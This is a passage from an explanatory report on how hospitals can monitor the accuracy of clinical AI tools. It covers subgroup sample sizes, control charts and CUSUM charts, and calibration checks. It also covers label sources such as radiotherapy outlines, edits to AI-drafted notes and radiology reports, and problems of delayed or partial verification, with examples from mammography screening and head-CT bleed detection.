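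At 2,000 scans a month, collecting 55,300 would take more than two years, during which the tool or its patients could change several times. Researchers outside AI face the same problem. *Evaluation of six different tests for Schistosoma haematobium diagnosis* (2026) describes a plan to screen 1,200 schoolchildren for a parasitic worm to find about 60 who had it.

Assuming that groups are equal in size is also generous. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, finding 139 bleeds in it would take about 27,700 scans picked at random from all patients. Deliberately picking more scans from that group would reduce the number, as would other sampling designs. Fewer scans are also needed when groups overlap. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used essentially the same formula to plan a study of chest X-ray software at two British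 hospital trusts. They needed 383 X-rays for each group, but one X-ray could count toward several groups, such as women, inpatients and people over 60.

Separate figures justify some of this extra work because an average can hide where a tool performs poorly. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) examined software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The software's sensitivity was highest for large central clots and declined toward the smallest arterial branches. According to the paper, an AI that mainly finds clots radiologists would see anyway adds little where they most need help.

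Checking groups separately can even require fewer labels when only one group is affected. Suppose sensitivity drops from 90% to 70% in one of four equal groups and stays the same in the others. Overall sensitivity falls only to 85%, and detecting that drop takes 253 bleeds. For the affected group alone, the formula gives about 20. Testing four groups creates four chances of a false alarm, so the hospital should use a stricter test for each, which raises the number to about 28 per group, or 112 in all. The formula is rough with so few cases, but 112 is still less than half of 253. However, the hospital must have chosen the right groups beforehand, and it would still have only an imprecise estimate of each group's sensitivity.

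### Control charts

The calculations so far treat monitoring as a single test, but a hospital monitoring its AI receives new results every week or month. Factories have long used *control charts* for this kind of data, and Feng and colleagues recommend adapting them to clinical AI. A control chart helps separate the ordinary ups and downs of a stable process from a change with a particular cause.

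The hospital first draws a horizontal line at the *baseline*, the average result while the tool is working normally. It then draws *control limits* above and below the line, far enough away that ordinary variation will rarely cross them. A common choice is three standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical distance of a result from the average. The hospital adds a point for each new period, and somebody must investigate any point outside the limits, which is called a *signal*.

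In the head-CT example, suppose the hospital checks enough random scans each month to find 25 bleeds, which means about 500 scans and 25 hours of reading. The baseline miss rate is 10%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points for 25 bleeds. The upper limit is three standard deviations above the baseline, or 28%, so eight or more missed bleeds in a month would cross it. With a stable tool, this would happen by chance about once in 36 years. But if the miss rate rose to 20%, the chart would take nine months on average to signal.

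The hospital could narrow the limits to two standard deviations, so that six missed bleeds would be enough to trigger an alarm. The average delay would fall to under three months, but a stable tool would cause a false alarm about every two and a half years. That seems a good trade-off for a single chart, but a hospital with 50 such charts would have about 20 false alarms a year.

Statisticians describe this trade-off with two *average run lengths*, the average number of points before a false alarm and before a true one. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter on control charts in healthcare, explains that improving one usually worsens the other. With normally distributed results and limits at three standard deviations, a stable process produces one false alarm in about 370 points. This figure doesn't hold for rare events. In an example from NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a count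 averages 0.8 per period, and its risk of crossing the upper limit by chance is nine in a thousand instead of one in a thousand. The lower limit is zero, so the chart can't show an improvement either. A hospital that expects less than one missed bleed a week in its sample has the same problem and would do better to plot longer periods.

A basic chart also treats each point separately, so it reacts slowly to a modest but lasting change. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart keeps a running score. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, sets out the scoring for yes-or-no outcomes. To watch for a miss rate that rises from 10% to 20%, the hospital would add 0.69 for every missed bleed and subtract 0.12 for every bleed the tool caught, so about six catches cancel one miss. The score never goes below zero. At the usual 10% miss rate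 it keeps returning to zero, but at 20% it tends to climb until it crosses the limit. A risk-adjusted version adjusts for how difficult each case was, so that a run of faint bleeds doesn't look like a fault in the software.

A higher limit on a CUSUM chart again means fewer false alarms and slower detection. *KAISEN* (2026) tested three limits on models that predict disease risk, introducing an artificial shift in each of 48 runs. Doubling the limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but the chart detected the shift in 38 runs instead of 41, and the average delay in those runs roughly doubled.

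*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Dutch radiotherapy department used control charts to monitor an AI in clinical use. The software outlines organs on scans so that staff can plan where the radiation should go. The charts tracked how much staff changed each outline before a doctor approved the plan. The team set the limits at two standard deviations and added rules for patterns, such as nine points in a row on the same side of the baseline.

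Over six months, the charts marked 93 of 3,093 outlines as outliers. Staff investigated each by hand and found that 12 were human errors. The charts also showed 16 runs of points on one side of the baseline. Four concerned the upper arm bone after a software upgrade, and staff had noticed the same decline in their daily work. The other 12 runs were temporary and stayed within the limits. The team did not measure how many real problems the charts missed.

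The baseline also needs enough checked cases. The Dutch team had to calculate its limits from live data because staff had corrected the outlines more heavily when they tested the software before its introduction. The team accepted as few as about ten outlines for some organs, although van Acht and colleagues cite advice that such charts need 300. In the head-CT example, a baseline from 30 bleeds would have a margin of about 11 points. A hospital could easily set its limits around the wrong value and then get constant alarms, or no alarm when it needed one.

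### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

Some hospitals may prefer to run an ordinary statistical test every week and act on any change that is significant at the 5% level, but repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%, because that figure applies to a single test. If a hospital tests each week's new cases separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Mayo's platform had a similar problem because it tested 126 inputs at once.

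Adding each week's cases to all the earlier ones helps, because successive tests then share most of their data, but the risk of a false finding still grows with each test. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated this risk for researchers who repeatedly compared two cancer treatments. When the treatments were equally good, the chance of a false finding was 5% with one look at the data, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with 50 (about a year of weekly looks). If the looks continued indefinitely, a false finding would be certain.

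Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter. For ten looks, a significance level of about 1% at each one keeps the overall risk at 5%. But a stricter test needs more labels. Noticing the head-CT tool's fall to 80% in a single look takes 69 bleeds at the 5% level and 108 at the 1% level. The researcher must also choose the number of looks in advance, which is possible in a trial that ends but awkward for a hospital that intends to monitor its AI for as long as it uses it. Sequential tests, such as the one in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), control the risk however often somebody looks.

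### What calibration needs in addition

To check calibration, the hospital needs the AI's predicted risks as well as its flags, and enough patients at every level of risk. The simplest check compares the number of patients who had the outcome with the number the model predicted. If the outcome affects 5% of patients, estimating the ratio of these two numbers to within roughly 20% requires about 1,900 patients, according to Whittle and colleagues' formula. But a model can pass this check if it overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others, because the errors can cancel out in the total.

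A calibration curve, which plots observed frequencies against predicted risks, can reveal such errors, but it is unreliable with few patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, with 100 patients in each. The observed risk on the curves ranged from about 0 to 30% for patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. A hospital relying on any one of these studies could have adjusted a model that needed no correction.

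A common rule of thumb is that drawing such a curve requires at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. At a prevalence of 5%, that means 4,000 patients. Riley and colleagues consider the rule only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the predicted risks are spread. *External validation of clinical prediction models* shows that a sample can be large enough for the AUROC and too small for calibration. In its simulated studies of a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, each with about 100 clots, the range for the AUROC was only 0.09 wide. The range for the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, was 0.46 wide, and doubling the number of patients narrowed it only to 0.33. In a worked example from Whittle and colleagues, estimating the slope precisely required 949 patients, of whom 408 had the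 outcome.

A hospital can repeat the check on a moving window of recent patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* did this for models that predicted whether COVID-19 patients in New York would be alive after 28 days. Each check used 2,000 patients, and the window moved forward by 500 patients at a time. A small hospital might need years to fill such a window, and the oldest cases in it would be a poor guide to how the model performs now.

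## Where do correct answers come almost free from ordinary care?

In some uses of clinical AI, staff produce the correct answer anyway because the patient's care requires it. A radiotherapy team can't treat a patient until a clinician has approved the outlines of the organs near the tumour, so the hospital ends up with a checked answer for every outline the AI drew. Where care doesn't require outlines, getting them takes extra work. *An Overview and Case Study of the Clinical AI Model Development* (Lu, Strout and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team in Boston built an AI to detect aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery. The team could take the position and width of each bulge from radiologists' reports. But nobody outlines the aorta in ordinary care, so the team had to use outside annotators, and faults in their outlines of the chest section added three months to the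 project.

Checking by people is cheap when five conditions hold:

1. A reference standard exists, so people can agree on what the correct answer is.
2. Staff apply it to every case, including those in which the AI found nothing.
3. The answer arrives soon, within hours or days.
4. The answer does not depend on the AI's output.
5. Recording the answer adds little to the work staff already do.

| Use of the AI | Standard exists | Every case | Soon | Independent of the AI | Little extra work |
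|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining organs for radiotherapy | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drafting visit notes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flagging bleeds on head CT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Forecasting glucose from a worn sensor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Predicting missed appointments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Predicting transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
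| Finding cancer on screening mammograms | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Answering questions about a patient's record | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |

The scores are rough and would differ between hospitals. The last two uses are included for comparison, because women who aren't recalled don't have a biopsy and nobody routinely checks a language model's answers about a record. None of the eight uses meets all five conditions. Independence is always the weak point, because clinicians who see the AI's output may be swayed by it or act on it.

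### Outlines of organs for radiotherapy

AI software now often draws the first outlines of the radiation target and the healthy organs around it, and a clinician corrects them. If the hospital keeps both versions, a short program can compare them.

The usual measure of agreement is the *Dice score*:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the AI's outline + size of the final outline)

The Dice score is 1 if the AI's outline and the clinician's corrected outline are identical, and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose the AI marks 100 cm³ as bladder, the clinician's corrected version contains 110 cm³, and 95 cm³ lies inside both. The Dice score is then 2 × 95 / (100 + 110), or 0.90.

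Two outlines can have a high Dice score and still be far apart in one place. *Cone Beam Computed Tomography (CBCT)-Based Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* compared the AI's outlines with physicians' corrected ones in four patients and found a mean Dice score of 0.91 for the bladder, but the outlines were on average 24 mm apart at the point where they differed most. *Surface Dice* instead measures how much of the two surfaces lies within a set distance of each other, such as 3 mm.

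*Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) used surface Dice to track a commercial tool at a large London department for 18 months. About 40 staff corrected the outlines, and every two months a program compared the AI's outlines with the approved ones. The program failed for 6% of patients, leaving 1,255. The share of outlines that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%, and the mean surface Dice from 0.87 to 0.97.

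Part of the software's large apparent improvement came from a change in what counted as correct. After two months the department changed how it outlined the top of the thigh bone to match the AI. It also set the software to enlarge the spinal cord outline by 1 mm, and the vendor fixed an outline of the heart. Without these three structures, surface Dice stayed about the same, but the unedited share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Staff said they had stopped making corrections that wouldn't affect the treatment. Mason and colleagues think some of the change was probably due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, but they couldn't separate the two effects.

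The share of outlines that staff edit is a poor measure of error, even when practice is stable. Staff edited 85% of the bladder outlines, but the mean surface Dice for the bladder was 0.98, so most of the edits were small. Comparing the software's outlines with the final ones was more useful for finding unusual cases. It showed that in one two-month period the software had outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients, and the department reported the fault to the vendor. It also showed that somebody had used the wrong outlining tool for one patient.

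Even a substantial correction may be a matter of opinion. According to *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool*, experts' outlines differ from each other about as much as the AI's outlines differ from theirs. A corrected outline can also keep some of the AI's error. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* compared several versions with a reference outline in 25 patients. For the target, the Dice score was 0.74 for the AI's outlines, 0.81 after an oncologist corrected them, and 0.85 for the same oncologist's hand-drawn outlines. A hospital that used the corrected target outlines as labels would therefore probably overrate the software. For the bladder, the corrected outlines were as good as the hand-drawn ones.

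A department can avoid AI-influenced outlines by testing the software on earlier patients, whose outlines staff drew by hand before it arrived. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* describes such a test on 50 people with rectal cancer. The AI can't have influenced those outlines, but they are little help in checking how it performs on this month's patients.

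All these labels take clinicians' time, but the hospital spends that time on care, not monitoring. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, outlining the organs of a head and neck patient took a median of 55 minutes by hand, and reviewing and adjusting the AI's version took 17. Few hospitals would pay for 17 minutes per patient just to check their software. Since the review has to happen anyway, monitoring adds only the comparison program and the time somebody spends on its results.

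### Dictated and AI-drafted notes

Hospitals could compare drafts with signed notes long before AI wrote the drafts. A doctor dictated a note, speech recognition software turned the recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text and the doctor signed it. Dictation has a clear reference standard, because the recording preserves what the doctor said. For *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018), Zhou, Blackley and colleagues made their own careful transcripts of 217 recordings from 2016 and compared every version of each note with them. At least one error that could affect the patient's future care appeared in 63.6% of the software's versions, 14.7% of the transcriptionists' versions and 7.8% of the signed notes.

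In the last step, doctors received 32 notes with such an error and signed 17 notes that still had one. A hospital that treated the signed note as correct would have missed about half of the serious errors that reached the doctor. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists leave for the doctor to fill in when they can't make out a word.

An AI tool that drafts a note from a conversation has no such simple standard, because writing a good note requires selecting and interpreting what people said. But the record system can store the draft and the signed version, and software can calculate the share of words changed by counting the words the doctor added, removed or replaced and dividing by the length of the final note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for a two-month pilot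 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply figures for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The share of words changed is a poor measure of how much the changes matter. One draft in the pilot included an instruction the physician had not proposed, to start aspirin for ankle pain. Removing it might change five words of a 400-word note, or about 1%, while turning a paragraph into a list could easily change 10%.

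Taylor and colleagues therefore also asked the physicians to rate some of their own notes for errors. They found omissions in 18% of the 356 rated notes, invented information in 11.5%, and wrongly included or misattributed details in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the notes, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Filling in the form took a median of only 38 seconds because the physician had been at the visit, usually a few hours earlier. At that rate, 100 ratings take about an hour, compared with 30 hours for Shah and colleagues' more detailed method. Even so, most physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite repeated reminders.

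### Does an edit mean that the AI made an error?

In the Davis pilot, 85% of the notes were edited, but physicians reported a problem in only 32% of the notes they rated. Although the two sets of notes were not the same, the gap suggests that many edits were made for reasons other than correcting errors.

Clinicians' explanations support this. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Seventeen mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record as a reason for editing, but more mentioned adding detail that their specialty needs (25), meeting billing or legal requirements (25) and making the note shorter or more professional (26). One specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case the patient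 turned out to have it. A neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded enough weeks of physical therapy for the insurer to approve an operation.

A hospital that counts only edits to clinical content may still count edits that don't correct an error. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classified 713 edits from 200 notes, and most concerned clinical matters. Tests, procedures and other orders appeared in 40.0% of edits, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%, while changes of terminology made up 11.6% and changes of tone or certainty 7.2%. But changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a clinical fact without showing that the draft was wrong, and the study did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. The edits were also hard to classify, with eight trained coders reaching only moderate agreement.

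Some edits add facts that were not in the AI's input. A physician may have seen a laboratory result that nobody mentioned during the visit, for example. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits that used a commercial note-writing tool and estimated that over 45% of edited notes contained at least one edit that the AI's input did not support. Most of the researchers worked for Abridge, which sells such a tool, and they were looking for edits that a model could learn from. They propose sorting edits by whether they change clinical content, whether the AI's input supports them, and whether they reflect one clinician's taste. This sorting is also useful for monitoring. A clinical edit that the input supports is the best evidence of an AI error, although an unsupported one may still show that the tool needs access to more of the record.

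Treating an unedited passage as correct is riskier. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with them adequately, and physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A monitoring system based on edits would have missed most of the errors in that experiment. The review *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

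Some clinicians hardly edit the AI's drafts. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 sections of draft and final notes from Irvine. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to analyse, 28 rewrote their drafts heavily and 4 accepted every section practically unchanged. Counting edits as errors would find almost no errors in the drafts those four received, even if the drafts were wrong.

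Edits also provide no information about drafts that clinicians ignore. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. If they mostly chose the good drafts, the edits would make the tool look better than it was.

Edits are therefore better for noticing change than for measuring accuracy. A sudden rise in medication edits is worth investigating, especially among clinicians whose habits had been stable. A fall is harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes as a sign of changes in physicians' vigilance, but that share would also rise if the drafts improved. Somebody has to read a few of the unedited notes to tell whether physicians have become less vigilant or the drafts have improved.

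### Image findings and the signed radiology report

A radiologist's signed report on a head scan normally states whether the scan shows a bleed, and that statement can serve as the label for checking the AI's flag. In about six weeks, the hospital in the running example would have the 2,770 labelled scans it needs to measure sensitivity, and it would avoid 231 hours of re-reading at five minutes per scan. A person or software still has to turn each report's text into a yes or no.

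*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) made this comparison for an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Of 53,880 scans, the AI reported a clot on 10.66%, and on 1.74% only the AI reported one. The AI's PPV was therefore about 84% with the radiologist's finding as the label. The radiologist may have missed a clot on some of the roughly 940 scans where only the AI reported one, in which case the true PPV was higher.

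Radiologists miss findings, sometimes more often than the AI does. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared an AI and routine reports with a separate reference standard on 495 head scans. The routine reports missed 8.1% of the bleeds and the AI missed 4.1%, but the AI raised 46 false alarms, compared with 11 in the reports. If the hospital had used the reports as labels, every bleed that only the AI found would have counted as another false alarm. *RADAR* (2026) puts the discrepancy rate in radiology reports at about 3–5% for routine readings and higher for emergency imaging. That rate covers all kinds of findings, but it is uncomfortably close to the 5% of scans that the AI in the running example gets wrong.

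One remedy is to re-read only the scans on which the AI and the report disagree. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study by Savage and colleagues that did this for 9,954 head scans. They accepted the answer where the AI and the report agreed, and specialist radiologists reviewed the 447 disagreements. At five minutes per scan, reviewing the disagreements would take 37 hours, compared with 830 hours for all the scans.

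This method can't find bleeds that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In the running example, the AI misses 10 of 100 bleeds. If the radiologist also misses 5 of those 10, nobody re-reads those 5 scans, and the hospital counts them as having no bleed. The hospital then knows of 95 bleeds, of which the AI found 90, so the AI's sensitivity appears to be about 95% instead of 90%. Shared misses are likely because small, faint bleeds are hard for both to detect. To estimate how many there are, the hospital would have to re-read some of the scans on which both found nothing.

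A radiologist's report can also seem to confirm an AI finding that was wrong. If the AI flags a harmless calcium deposit on the left as a bleed and the radiologist reports a real bleed on the right, a yes-or-no comparison counts the AI as correct. Benjamin and colleagues propose that radiologists use a voice command while dictating to link each finding to its place on the image, which would show whether they and the AI had found the same thing. They consider labels taken from the report text alone easier and cheaper to obtain than expert review but inferior to it, and they expect the links to close much of that gap. The proposal requires reporting software that can create the links and radiologists who choose to use them.

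### Forecasts that events soon settle

Some models predict an event that the hospital will record anyway. A program can compare each prediction with the recorded outcome as soon as the forecast period ends, so nobody has to judge whether the prediction was right.

Glucose forecasts for people with diabetes are perhaps the clearest case. A wearable sensor commonly records a value every five minutes, or 288 a day, so the label for a half-hour forecast arrives half an hour later. The average difference between predicted and measured values shows the forecasts' accuracy. For a model that warns of low glucose, usually defined as below 70 mg/dL, the hospital can calculate sensitivity and PPV as it would for head scans. But sensors make errors, and they leave gaps when they fail or fall off. In a hospital that relies on occasional blood tests, the label exists only if staff order a test, which they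 are more likely to do for a patient who seems unwell.

A clinic's booking system records who came and who didn't, so predictions of missed appointments are easy to check. A clinic with 2,000 appointments a month, 10% of them missed, records 200 missed and 1,800 kept appointments each month, which is enough for a calibration curve by the usual rule of thumb. The main weakness is inconsistent data entry. If a patient cancels an hour beforehand, one receptionist may record a missed appointment and another a cancellation. A new rule about late arrivals could also look like a change in the model's accuracy.

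For a model that predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, the label comes from the time the patient changes beds. That time is precise, but a transfer is an imperfect sign that a patient needed intensive care. Some patients who need it stay on the ward because the unit is full, some have chosen not to receive it, and some die before anyone can move them. A warning about any of these patients would count as a false alarm. If the hospital opened more intensive care beds, transfers could rise and the model could seem to underestimate risk, even though patients were no sicker. Also counting deaths and emergency resuscitations on the ward would catch some of the patients the transfer record misses.

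People may also act on a forecast and change the outcome. A patient who eats after a low-glucose warning may never have the predicted low, and a receptionist's phone call may bring in someone who would have stayed at home. Running a model silently, without showing its forecasts to users, keeps the labels independent of the AI. Stanford did this with its *DEPLOYR* software. A hospital can do the same before launch or when it tests a new version, but the labels are no longer independent once staff start using the forecasts.

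## Where are correct answers late, incomplete or impossible to obtain?

Hospitals learn within a day, through ordinary care, whether a prediction about a missed appointment was correct. Other answers take years, exist for only some patients, or depend on which expert gives them. A hospital can wait for late answers and can often adjust for patients whose answers were never checked, but it cannot observe how a patient would have done on a treatment she did not receive.

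### Delay in screening and long-term risk

When radiologists recall a woman because of a suspicious mammogram, further tests usually show within weeks whether she has cancer. If the AI and the radiologists all miss a cancer, the hospital finds out only if she develops symptoms or when she returns for her next screening. A cancer found between a clear result and the next screening is called an *interval cancer*. Women wait 1.5 to 2 years between screenings in Sweden, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and three years in the UK. The delay between an AI's output and the correct answer, or label, is called the *label lag*.

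The strongest recent evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that analysed data from 105,915 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI first gave each mammogram a score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and helped them find suspicious areas. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than 20%, the margin set in advance, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

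Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, and these results appeared in January 2026. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, so the comparison of more than 100,000 women depended on about 175 cases. A service that screens 10,000 women a year could expect about 16 interval cancers from each year's screening, which is enough to detect only a drastic decline in performance. The trial also measured the sensitivity of the AI and the radiologists together, so it doesn't show how many cancers the AI would have missed alone.

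MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial mammogram reader, but by the time the results appeared, a newer version, 2.1, had been available to clinics since December 2024. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For the 200 interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. But 24 interval cancers lost the highest score and 23 others gained it, so the two versions would have missed cancers in partly different groups of women.

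Running a new version on stored images avoids the wait for outcomes, which are already on file, but the images may be out of date. The Norwegian images all came from one model of X-ray unit, and the newest were about six years old when version 2.1 reached clinics.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany between July 2021 and February 2023. The software was updated ten times in that period, and three of the updates changed the AI models. Counting the interval cancers will take two to three years of follow-up, and the eventual figure will cover a mixture of software versions.

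The German software also alerted radiologists when they judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077, of whom 204 turned out to have cancer. Rejecting it for the other 1,156 may have spared women needless tests or left cancers undiscovered, and only the follow-up can show which.

The length of follow-up can change the measured sensitivity more than a software update does. Kelly and colleagues also tested Google's system on 115,973 older British mammograms. Its sensitivity was 91% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found. When they counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, including those from the next screening round, it was 54%, compared with 44% for the first human reader. Anyone comparing two products therefore needs to know how long each study followed the women.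 *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, of which seven checked a cancer registry for women with clear results and six counted only the cancers found at screening.

Even the longer count needs interpretation, because a later cancer may not have been visible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in 69%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a similar review of 46 cancers, in which radiologists classed 17% as clear misses and 41% as true negatives. The rest showed faint signs that a reader could reasonably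 have overlooked. After waiting two or three years for the labels, a hospital still needs radiologists to work out which cancers the AI could have caught.

The records may also be incomplete. Kelly and colleagues found that local screening services' databases could lack interval cancers, so they added known cases to match the rates in a national system. Confirming a false alarm can take even longer. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined mammograms that an AI had rated high-risk and both radiologists had called normal. It counted a woman as cancer-free at the original screening only after two more clear screening rounds, which could take six years.

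Labels for long-term risk scores arrive even later. If a clinic uses an AI in 2026 to predict each patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, the last labels will arrive in 2036, by which time the clinic will probably have replaced the software. Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The clinic could likewise count heart attacks in the first year. If 10,000 patients had an average ten-year risk of 10% and heart attacks came at an even rate, about 100 would occur that year. Chance alone moves such a count by about 20 either way, so the clinic could notice if the model was wrong by a third but not by a tenth. The early count is also a poor check on predictions for healthy 45-year-olds, whose heart attacks mostly come later.

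### Partial checking

Biopsies, operations and second readings mostly go to patients whose cases already look suspicious. In *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, a hospital study of a stool test for hidden blood, doctors examined the gut with a camera in 71% of patients who tested positive and 29% of those who tested negative. When some kinds of case are more likely than others to be checked, calculating sensitivity from the checked patients alone gives a wrong answer. This error is called *verification bias*.

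The head-CT tool flags 185 scans a month and misses 10 bleeds among the other 1,815. If a radiologist re-reads all the flagged scans but only a random 10% of the others, the random sample will contain, on average, one of the ten missed bleeds.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Scans checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 95 | 185 | 100% |
| Not flagged | 1 | 181 | 182 | 10% |

Among the checked scans, the tool flagged 90 of 91 bleeds, so its sensitivity appears to be 98.9% but is actually 90%. It left 181 of the 276 checked bleed-free scans unflagged, which makes its specificity appear to be 66% instead of the true 95%. Only the PPV, 90 of 185, is right, because the radiologist checked every flagged scan.

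The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, uses the results within each group to estimate what the unchecked scans contain. One in 182 of the checked unflagged scans showed a bleed, so all 1,815 should contain about 10. Dividing each count by its group's chance of being checked gives the same answer:

sensitivity = (90 / 1) / (90 / 1 + 1 / 0.1) = 90 / 100 = 90%

Each unflagged scan that the radiologist re-read stands for ten. The same weights bring the specificity back to 95%.

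Correcting for partial verification can greatly change estimates of a test's accuracy. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, applied such a correction to an old study of diaphanography, a test that looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. Among those 88, sensitivity was 79% and specificity was 80%. After correction, specificity rose to 97% but sensitivity fell to 29%, which means the test had probably missed most of the cancers.

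A corrected estimate can still be very imprecise. In the head-CT example, the estimate depends on how many of the ten missed bleeds are in the sample. In about 35% of months the sample would include none of them, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100%. In about 19% of months it would include two, and the corrected sensitivity would be 82%. For diaphanography, the 95% range around the corrected estimate of 29% ran from 13% to 45%.

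The correction also fails if the choice of cases depends on something other than the AI's output that is related to the disease. Suppose the radiologist re-reads 182 unflagged scans from the patients with the worst headaches, instead of a random 182, and finds five of the ten missed bleeds. Giving each a weight of ten produces an estimate of 50 missed bleeds instead of ten, and the sensitivity appears to be 64%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the PPV can be wrong for the same reason if doctors check only some of the flagged patients and choose them partly for reasons other than the AI's output.

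A hospital can include the reason for each check in the calculation if it recorded that reason, but it can't include a doctor's unrecorded hunch. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to prostate screening, where the results of several tests together determine who has a biopsy. A hospital could similarly estimate the number of bleeds for each combination of AI flag and radiologist's opinion.

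When nobody knows why some correct answers are missing, any correction for them rests on "ultimately uncheckable assumptions". *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test*, the source of that phrase, recommends examining how far the result depends on those assumptions. In the head-CT example, 1,633 unflagged scans remain unread. Sensitivity would be 98.9% if none of them showed a bleed and 5% if all of them did. Only outside knowledge or a random sample of the unread scans can rule out the second possibility, even though it is absurd.

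Weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody checks. For example, *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* notes that studies of thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck, generally have tissue results only for nodules that surgeons removed. Patients whose doctors chose to watch and wait are left out of the calculation, and most of them probably have harmless nodules. The AI's reported performance is therefore likely to be too optimistic. Removing a random sample of harmless-looking nodules would solve the statistical problem but would be unethical.

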